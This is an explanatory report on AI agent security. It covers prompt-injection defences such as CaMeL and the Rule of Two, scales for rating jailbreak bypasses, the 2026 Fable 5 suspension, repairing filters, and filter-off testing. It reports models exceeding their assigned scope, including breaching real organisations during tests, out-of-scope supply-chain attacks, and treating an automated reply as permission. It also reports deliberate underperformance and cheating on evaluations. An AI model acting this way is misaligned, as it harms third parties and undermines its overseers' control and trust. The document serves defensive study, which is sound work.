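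The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL exploited the way agents pass work to one another. One agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which treated those instructions as a trusted request from its user. A modified version that sends data and instructions through separate channels stopped all of these attacks, but lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers ran every test without policies on data, so the results measure only the effect of separating plans from data. Policies would stop more attacks on values, but would probably block some legitimate tasks too.

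CaMeL's approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for what might appear on the screen. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' normal performance. An attacker could also mislead them into taking a harmful branch of the plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Policies are little help here because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

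### Design patterns, the Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach: building agents that can do less. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be made reliably safe, and they describe six patterns for doing it.

| Pattern | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Can't handle requests nobody foresaw |
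| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Malicious data can change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The second model's output may be corrupted |
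| Code then execute | The agent writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Malicious data can change values unless policies check them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | The prompt can still influence the first step |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can end up being sent to accounts, but it can't cause the agent to send anything else.

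The action selector and context minimisation patterns are the most useful against a malicious user. A shop's chatbot that can only look up an order or link to a settings page can't do much damage, however the user words a request. The other patterns mainly protect the user from third parties.

Meta's Rule of Two is a quick test for a finished design. It draws on a similar rule for the Chromium browser and on Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of agent abilities. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

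- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. The rule is easy to apply, but it is less strict than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' standard. An agent with A and C but no private data satisfies the rule, yet a hijacker could still use it to send spam or fill in forms on strangers' websites. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam, excessive privileges or help for attackers, and says it should supplement least privilege.

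People who use an agent but don't build one can restrict it with Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for users at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting switches off or limits live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services. Browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

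In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode mostly removes C. Malicious instructions in a saved page may still distort ChatGPT's answer, but there are far fewer ways for the user's data to reach an attacker. The restriction doesn't depend on detecting the attack. It disables many of the features that make an agent useful, and OpenAI says most people don't need it. It also isn't designed to restrain a malicious user, who can leave it off on a personal account.

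### An email assistant with and without limits

Suppose an office manager asks an LLM assistant to summarise today's messages and answer any supplier who wants a delivery date. The mailbox holds 40,000 messages, including 30 from today, and one of today's messages contains hidden instructions from an attacker.

In the unrestricted version, the assistant has the manager's full access to the mailbox. In the restricted version, it can open only today's messages, and a model without tools reads them. It can draft replies only to existing contacts, and the manager approves each draft. It can send at most 20 messages a day, can archive messages but not delete them, and can't load anything from the web.

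| What the attacker wants | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | The assistant could search all 40,000 and send them anywhere | It can reach only 30, and can't write to an unknown address |
| Fraudulent emails in the manager's name | It could write to every contact at once | It can only draft replies, which the manager may reject, and can send at most 20 a day |
| A warning hidden from the manager | It could delete the message permanently | It could archive the message, which the manager can recover |
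| A false summary or delivery date | Possible | Still possible, unless the manager notices |

If the attacker is one of the suppliers the restricted assistant is answering, the reply could still contain information from the other 29 messages, perhaps in a form that isn't visible in the draft. A CaMeL policy could forbid using one person's message in a reply to another. But that would also block some of the assistant's legitimate work, since it may need a message from the warehouse to tell a supplier the delivery date.

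Meta gives two other ways to protect a similar assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which keeps out most malicious text but makes it useless for new customers. It could also run without access to private data, which is practical for a test system but not for managing someone's mailbox.

The wording of the manager's request also matters. Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked best when users let outside material decide what the agent should do. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks, but no more than 64% of the time when the user had named the action. It is therefore safer to ask the agent to "answer suppliers who want a delivery date" than to "deal with whatever my emails ask for".

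If the manager jailbreaks the assistant to write scam emails, requiring the manager to approve drafts gives no protection. The restriction to existing contacts and the cap of 20 messages a day still apply, as long as the manager can't change them. Neither limit stops the manager from copying the text into another email program.

### Where permissions fail

Tool permissions reduce harm most when the attacker wants the agent's access to accounts, money or machines. They don't stop the model from giving a user dangerous information, unless it needs a tool to get that information, for example to search for something it doesn't know.

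Confirmation is only as reliable as the person giving it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a user approves about 999 harmless requests for each one they should reject, and gets used to clicking yes. The researchers also note that a draft email is fairly easy to check on a desktop computer but much harder to check through a voice assistant. Designers should therefore use confirmations sparingly and keep the caps, which work even if the user approves everything.

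The software that enforces the limits may also contain mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of where some values came from, particularly when untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, so a value may keep a trusted label it should have lost. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's guarantee holds only if the record of sources is accurate and no action bypasses the check. The check also enforces whatever permissions the organisation has set, even if they are too generous.

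In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Before relying on the limits on an agent's access, an operator should therefore test them by trying forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment, and repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool or changes a permission.

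## Rating a discovered bypass and responding to it

Developers learn of bypasses from researchers, customers, their own monitoring and sometimes the news. They must then decide how serious a bypass is and what to do while it still works. Attackers can keep using the technique if developers respond too slowly, but an excessive response can take a useful model away from everyone.

### From the first report to the repair

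A team that hears of a bypass should reproduce it, measure its capability gain, rate it, contain it, repair the safeguard and review earlier traffic, in roughly that order. If the reproduced bypass looks dangerous, the team should take containment measures that require little effort without waiting for a rating, because it can relax them later.

To reproduce the bypass, the team tries the technique from an ordinary account against the whole deployment, including the filters. Kumari notes in *Explained* that a prompt that fails once may work when someone repeats or modifies it, so one failure proves little. Even if ten independent attempts all fail, the technique could still work about a quarter of the time, since a technique with a 26% success rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05). The team should also try the technique on other tasks in the same domain to see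 how much it unlocks.

The team measures capability gain by giving the same tasks to the bypassed model, weaker models and ordinary tools. Suppose the bypassed model finds 8 of 10 flaws planted in a test program, an older public model finds 7, and a free scanner finds 6. These counts are close, but the team should also check which flaws each one found, because a single serious flaw that only the bypassed model can find may matter more than the other seven it found. The team should also add harder tasks than those in the original report, because whoever found the bypass may have stopped at the first convincing demonstration.

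### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

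A bypass gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 means that the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
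- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help a hacking expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at handling language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If the bypassed model lists 50 possible flaws and only 3 are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones, so the model has saved less of the expert's work.

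The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The developer can raise this level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a bypass that is worse when combined with another. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers through widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbroken model finds the flaw in a copy of the software.

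| | In December 2021, before any other tool could find it | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | The location of the flaw | The location of the flaw |
| What attackers can use instead | Nothing comparable | Public descriptions and every scanner |
| Capability gain | High | 0 |
| Other three axes | Count towards the total | Not scored |
| Result | Severe | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, but the baseline has changed. The team should therefore date each rating and revisit it. A bypass's capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, but its discoverability jumps if someone publishes the technique, so its severity can rise or fall even if the model doesn't change.

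The choice of baseline can also create a perverse incentive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four frontier models FAR.AI tested were cheap to jailbreak. If those models count as tools that attackers already have, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of bypasses at every other company. The lower rating accurately reflects the extra harm from one more bypass, but every developer could then excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to the others. Regulators might want a second rating that assumes the other models are properly guarded.

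### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a similar system intended for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a bypass is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it.

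| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesigning the technique |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
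| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating, because a simple sum can put bypasses in the wrong order. Suppose one bypass helps attackers only slightly (1) but works on everything (3), suits novices (3) and is already public (3), for a total of 10. Another gives an expert nearly the full power of an unguarded model (3), but only for one kind of attack (1), and it is hard to use (0) and took extensive resources to find (0), for a total of 4. The ceiling keeps the first from being rated critical, and the floor keeps the second from being rated low. In Anthropic's draft, a developer can raise the second bypass's rating at its discretion but can't lower the first's.

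A single bypass can fit both ends of the capability gain score. If a weak model loses all its safeguards, an attacker gets everything the model can do, which suggests a 3, but may be no better off than with a free alternative, which suggests a 0. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools implies that such a bypass should get a 0. The Forum says that a bypass scored 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should deal with it through ordinary platform policies and security ratings.

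The framework is a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Tom's Hardware calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's proposal, but Anthropic helped found the Forum, so the similarity is weak evidence that independent experts would choose the same measures.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* shows how different a rating can look without capability gain. Its score combines the share of AI companies affected, the share of models affected, the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and the quality of the answers:

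score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

A technique that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. The score helps in deciding which techniques other developers should hear about, but a technique could score highly even if it only extracts material that anyone can find in a library.

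### Rating the deployment as well as the technique

Both cyber scales rate what a bypass adds to an attacker's skills, so they can badly understate the danger when an assistant has access to other people's data. Suppose someone tricks an office assistant into forwarding a company's payroll file. Any email program can forward a file, so the capability gain is close to 0. The harm comes from the access the operator gave the assistant.

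Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Operators should therefore use the developer's rating as one input and then consider what the bypassed model could reach in their own systems.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Neither scale existed in June 2026, when the US government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The episode is the clearest case so far of an all-or-nothing response.

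- On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.
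- On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.
- On 30 June the government lifted the controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

The directive did not ban all use, but Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by suspending access for everyone. A company can respond more narrowly only if it has already built the controls to do so. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

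Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and argued, based on its tests of weaker models, that other models could do what the bypassed model did. If those tests were right, the demonstrated results would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. But Anthropic wrote that scale after the suspension, and its defence rested on the axis that can end the scoring.

Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. White House AI adviser David Sacks called the problem a "safety issue" for Anthropic to remedy and hoped Fable would then return to general release. The officials' reasoning supports acting quickly under uncertainty, but it doesn't directly answer the claim that other models could do the same.

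The government's position has some merit, because Anthropic's comparison covered only the tasks that Amazon's researchers had tried. Fable 5 was stronger than the models it was compared with, so the same technique might have unlocked harder tasks that those models couldn't do. A few days after the launch, outsiders had little basis for ruling this out.

Even so, nationality was a poor basis for containing the bypass. The directive would have let a malicious American keep using the technique while cutting off a foreign employee who used Fable for spreadsheets. Restricting cybersecurity requests for everyone would have matched the reported danger much better. Anthropic also said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, which would have made it harder for the company to offer a narrower remedy.

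The repair was much narrower than the suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter tuned to block the technique Amazon had reported. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the export controls ended. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

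The repair also inconvenienced harmless users. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) notes that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8. If the bypass gave attackers almost nothing, these users put up with the change for very little extra safety, though they were still much better off than during the suspension.

### Responses between doing nothing and shutting down

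A developer has several milder options than withdrawing a model, and can combine them.

| Response | How it limits harm | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows attacks that need many answers | Does little about an attack that needs one answer |
| Account suspension | Removes a known attacker | The attacker may open or steal another account |
| Wider safety margin | Blocks more borderline requests | More false positives |
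| Disabling one feature | Removes a tool or input that the bypass needs | Everyone loses the feature |
| Temporary fallback for a whole domain | Sends all recognised requests in the domain to a weaker model | Defenders and researchers lose the stronger model |
| Full suspension | Ends misuse of the hosted model | Everyone loses the model |

Rate limits work best against long projects. In the earlier example of a project with 50 steps, a technique that worked 75% of the time needed about 67 attempts. A limit of 20 cybersecurity requests a day would stretch the project into a fourth day, which gives monitors more time to notice it. But an attacker with four accounts could finish in one day, so the limit should apply to each verified person or organisation where possible. If the limit covers only requests that a filter labels as cybersecurity, a disguised request may not count towards it. A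 limit on all requests avoids this problem but restricts every user.

A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a filter blocks in case some are dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, and the margin determines how much of the safer categories the filter blocks.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
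| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

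Widening the margin is quick because it needs no retraining. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger and normally blocks anything above 70. If requests disguised with a new technique score around 50, lowering the threshold to 40 will block most of them immediately, but it will also block every debugging request that scores between 40 and 70. If the disguised requests score around 5, the developer would have to block nearly everything to catch them, and so would need a different response.

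Disabling a feature can stop a bypass that the filter doesn't detect. If a bypass works only through uploaded files, for example, turning off uploads stops it however well an attacker hides the request. If the concern is what the model does with a particular tool, the developer can withdraw that tool and leave the rest of the service running. The team has to check that the bypass depends on the feature, because attackers may be able to paste the same material into the prompt.

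Temporarily falling back to the weaker model for a whole domain, such as cybersecurity, makes sense when the team knows that a bypass affects that domain but doesn't yet know how far. The filter then only has to recognise the subject of a request, which is easier than judging the user's purpose, though it can still miss a request disguised as another subject. The developer could avoid such misses by briefly sending all requests from unverified users to the weaker model, but this would amount to withdrawing the main model from the public.

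Restricting a model after a bypass also hinders people who use it to prevent attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells firms to weigh the benefits of their models to defenders, because many cyber capabilities are dual use. Blocking all vulnerability finding for a month could leave real flaws unrepaired. Anthropic tries to let Fable find flaws that many widely available models can find, reasoning that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about them.

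Developers can decide in advance which responses each rating triggers and who may order them. A low rating might lead to account suspensions and a routine repair, and a critical one to immediate fallback for the domain. Each restriction should have a date by which someone must renew or remove it, because otherwise few people inside the company will have a reason to reopen a service that seems safer closed. Customers also need a plan, such as testing their software with a second model beforehand. The June directive left Anthropic's other models available, so a business that had already done this with one of them could have kept working.

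### Repairing a filter from a few examples

Containment gives the team time to repair the filter. Blocking the exact reported prompt is easy but nearly useless, because an attacker can evade the block by changing a few words. The filter has to learn to recognize the general technique, often from very few examples.

Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, an early study of repairing safeguards after an attack instead of trying to make them perfect beforehand. Their methods start by having a language model write many new jailbreaks similar to the ones observed, a step they call proliferation. The most effective of their five methods fine-tuned an input filter to block the new examples. After the team observed just one example of each jailbreak strategy, this method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than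 15 on a test set that differed more from the observed examples.

An attack that had succeeded 48% of the time would therefore succeed less than 0.2% of the time if it closely resembled the observed one, and less than 3.2% if it differed as much as those in the second set. That is a large reduction from so few examples, but a determined attacker could still find a variant that works by trying more of them. The results also depended on how many new jailbreaks the language model wrote and how good that model was. When retraining the filter, a developer should include harmless requests with wording similar to the attacks, or the filter may learn to block those too.

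Later filters block more attacks from the start. Kumari reports that in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both requests and answers, lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That test measured protection against a prepared set of attacks and gives little evidence of how fast a team can respond to a new one. The Fable 5 repair is closer to what Peng and colleagues had in mind, since it was a filter aimed at a newly reported technique. However, the time between 12 and 30 June included negotiations and government review, so it is a poor measure of how long the engineering took.

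Fast repair helps only after someone notices the bypass. If misuse continues at a steady rate,

harm before the repair = harm per day × (days to notice + days to repair)

Suppose a team takes 20 days to notice a bypass and another 2 to repair it, and takes no other measures in the meantime. Halving the repair time shortens the misuse from 22 days to 21, while halving the time to notice shortens it to 12. A developer that can already retrain a filter in a few days should probably work next on monitoring and on making bypasses easier to report.

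After fixing a bypass, the team should rerun the original technique and new variants, then test ordinary requests for false positives. It should also keep the old attacks and rerun them whenever it changes the model or the filter, because an update can reopen a weakness.

### Reviewing earlier traffic

If the developer has kept earlier exchanges, it can also run the repaired filter over them to find out who used the bypass and what they obtained. This is one form of offline monitoring. The developer can then suspend accounts, warn people whose systems may be at risk and correct its severity rating. For example, if attackers used the bypass for work that other models can't do, the original estimate of capability gain was too low.

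The main argument for keeping all traffic for a period, such as Anthropic's 30 days, is that a bypass consists of exchanges that nothing flagged. Keeping only flagged exchanges would expose far fewer people, but it would leave no record of the bypass.

A 30-day limit on keeping records still loses some evidence. If an attacker starts using a bypass on 1 March and the developer discovers it on 20 April, the records go back only to 21 March and miss the first 20 days of misuse. Keeping records for longer would preserve more evidence but reduce privacy further.

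Storing conversations puts users' privacy at risk even if nobody searches them, because a thief, a court order or a curious employee could expose them. Searching them for past uses of the bypass also exposes some harmless conversations to reviewers. Suppose a developer has stored 10 million exchanges, 200 of which used the bypass, and the repaired filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 190 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 98% of the exchanges that reviewers open will be harmless. Reviewers can lower the number of harmless exchanges they read by starting with accounts that have several flags, and by having another model check the flagged exchanges first.

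Anthropic is testing an arrangement for businesses that leaves the data in the customer's own systems, which lowers the risk of a leak from the developer. But a bypass that the original monitor missed will stay hidden unless the customer keeps old exchanges and lets the developer's new filter search them. The contract should settle both the retention and the searches before an incident.

### Reporting a bypass

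Researchers outside the company often find a bypass first, so developers need a way to receive their reports. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that current arrangements are inadequate. It reports that a recently found universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though Sol was one of the two models on which FAR.AI's search had found no universal jailbreak. It also reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks.

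Publishing the details is harder to justify for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw. When a company announces a flaw in a program, customers can protect themselves by installing the update. Only the developer can repair a hosted model, so publishing a working jailbreak before the repair mostly helps attackers. A researcher can instead report the technique to the developer privately and publish a general description afterward.

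Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but it lets a developer keep the rating lower by discouraging publication, and someone else may find the technique independently. An agreed deadline for publishing at least the rating and the repair date would give the developer a reason to fix the bypass.

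Other developers have more reason to receive the details of a bypass than the public does, because a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share collections of jailbreaks with one another, according to the group's *Progress Update*. A small company that deploys an open-weight model may not receive these collections, so it has to watch for published techniques and test its own deployment against them.

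## Testing with the filter switched off and comparing designs

A developer can learn how much harm a bypass would do before one happens. It can switch off the content filter, attempt dangerous tasks in a controlled setting, and see which of the remaining limits stop them. Running legitimate tasks through the same versions of the system then shows how much each limit hinders them.

### A test plan

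The team first chooses tasks that represent the harm it fears. Some existing model should be able to do them, because otherwise a failure could be due to a lack of skill rather than the limits. For this reason, Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards on tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete.

The team then measures the model's full capability. Switching off the filter is not enough, because refusal training may still stop the model from doing things it would do under a good jailbreak. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version trained to answer everything. Even this version can underperform. Anthropic noticed its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considering refusal or deliberate underperformance on a small fraction of risky biology tasks, though the company didn't think this changed its conclusions.

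The test also needs strong elicitation, which means giving the model every reasonable chance to succeed, with good tools, a large computing budget, repeated attempts and expert help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability. Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the transcripts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training and built a second test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities.

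Next, the team adds the remaining limits one at a time and then together. Three limits give 2³ = 8 versions to test. Suppose a team tests two limits on a coding agent and gets these results:

| Version | Dangerous tasks completed, of 100 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 60 | 90 |
| Unlearning | 30 | 84 |
| Narrow tool permissions | 30 | 80 |
| Both | 28 | 75 |

Unlearning and narrow permissions each halve the number of dangerous tasks completed, from 60 to 30. If their effects were independent, using both would leave 15. It leaves 28, so the two limits mostly stop the same tasks, which the team could not have learned by testing each one separately. Adding narrow permissions to unlearning prevents 2 more dangerous tasks but also 9 legitimate ones.

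If customers can fine-tune the model, the team repeats the tests after fine-tuning it on harmless data as well as dangerous data, because either can restore suppressed knowledge. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

The legitimate tasks should come from the people the limits affect most. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through its API, yet professional biologists found it nearly unusable for their work. Both can be true because the refusal test covered general policy areas such as violence, not advanced biology. A count of refusals may also leave out requests that a weaker model answered.

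A few failed attempts to cause harm are weak evidence that a limit works, so the team should repeat each test many times. The team then switches the filter back on and pays skilled attackers to try to get past the whole system, which measures how hard a bypass is. It should report that result separately from the filter-off results, because a combined score can look good when the filter is strong, even if the model is dangerous.

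Filter-off tests can be dangerous. In July 2026 AISI was testing agents with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on, to match what a capable human attacker could do. During the testing, its security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI says investigators identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI responded by building both controls on when agents can reach the internet and monitoring meant to block malicious activity as it happens. A team without comparable containment should keep such tests offline, even though this makes them less realistic.

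### What the filter-off tests of 2026 measured

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, to Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback model. The difference between them is an estimate of how much an attacker gains by getting past the filter instead of being sent to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
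| Finding a new flaw and using it to write to a program's memory, or worse (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Building a full working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gain is small on CyberGym, which tests reproducing known flaws, but tenfold for building Firefox exploits. A designer who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that a bypass hardly matters. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so the 88.4% figure does not measure the chance that a bypassed Fable could break into someone's computer.

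The card also reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, so this is little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker, and an agent can do useful work in 27 turns. One outside team, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite very similar safeguards, and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. However, the team was attacking Opus 4.8, which most of the outside testers used as a stand-in for Fable 5. Their results therefore measure how hard the safeguards are to beat, not what Fable 5 would produce once they were bypassed.

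In chemistry, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better. Comparing against a control group is the right way to measure capability gain, although ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to take control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened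 cyber range* (2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI says these results show the models' minimum capabilities. That is a fair claim about their skill, since a larger budget or a human guide might have helped. But other features of the test made success easier than it would be in a real attack. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, one important Windows protection was off, and no security staff were there to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

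OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But those safeguards don't reduce what the model can do once they are bypassed, so Zero Energy still gives a rough idea of the capabilities they block.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved none of the firm's "Elite" challenges, which involve attacking current commercial software and hardware. The same model later solved Zero Energy. The results don't conflict, because the tasks differ, but a designer who had taken the first result as a limit on the model's hacking ability in general would have been wrong.

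A different AISI test measured how often models attack targets outside their assignment. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks on such targets, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures don't measure how much the model would help a malicious user. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

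The test still shows agent designers that an instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for software that blocks connections to out-of-scope systems. Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope. It also often asked for permission, and sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval.

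### When two safeguards fail together

If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous requests, it is tempting to conclude that only 0.01% get past both. This is true if they fail independently. If they fail on the same requests, 1% get past both and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general,

joint miss rate = (first safeguard's miss rate) × (second's miss rate on requests the first missed)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests. If the second misses 30% of the requests that got past the first, 0.3% get past both, which is 30 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

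A second filter doesn't give a second chance to catch an attack if it examines only what the first one flags. Fable 5's cyber filter starts with a probe that reads the model's activations on all traffic. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic and helps decide whether to block it. This saves computing power and reduces false positives, but requests that the probe misses never reach the language model. Suppose the probe misses 1% of dangerous requests and the language model wrongly clears 1% of the dangerous ones it receives. The pair then misses 1% + (99% × 1%) = 1.99%, nearly twice as much as the probe alone.

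To measure how often two separate checks miss the same requests, a team needs requests that get past the first. If the first check misses 1% of dangerous requests, testing 10,000 would produce only about 100 of these. A more efficient method is to have attackers target only the first check, then run every request that succeeds through the second.

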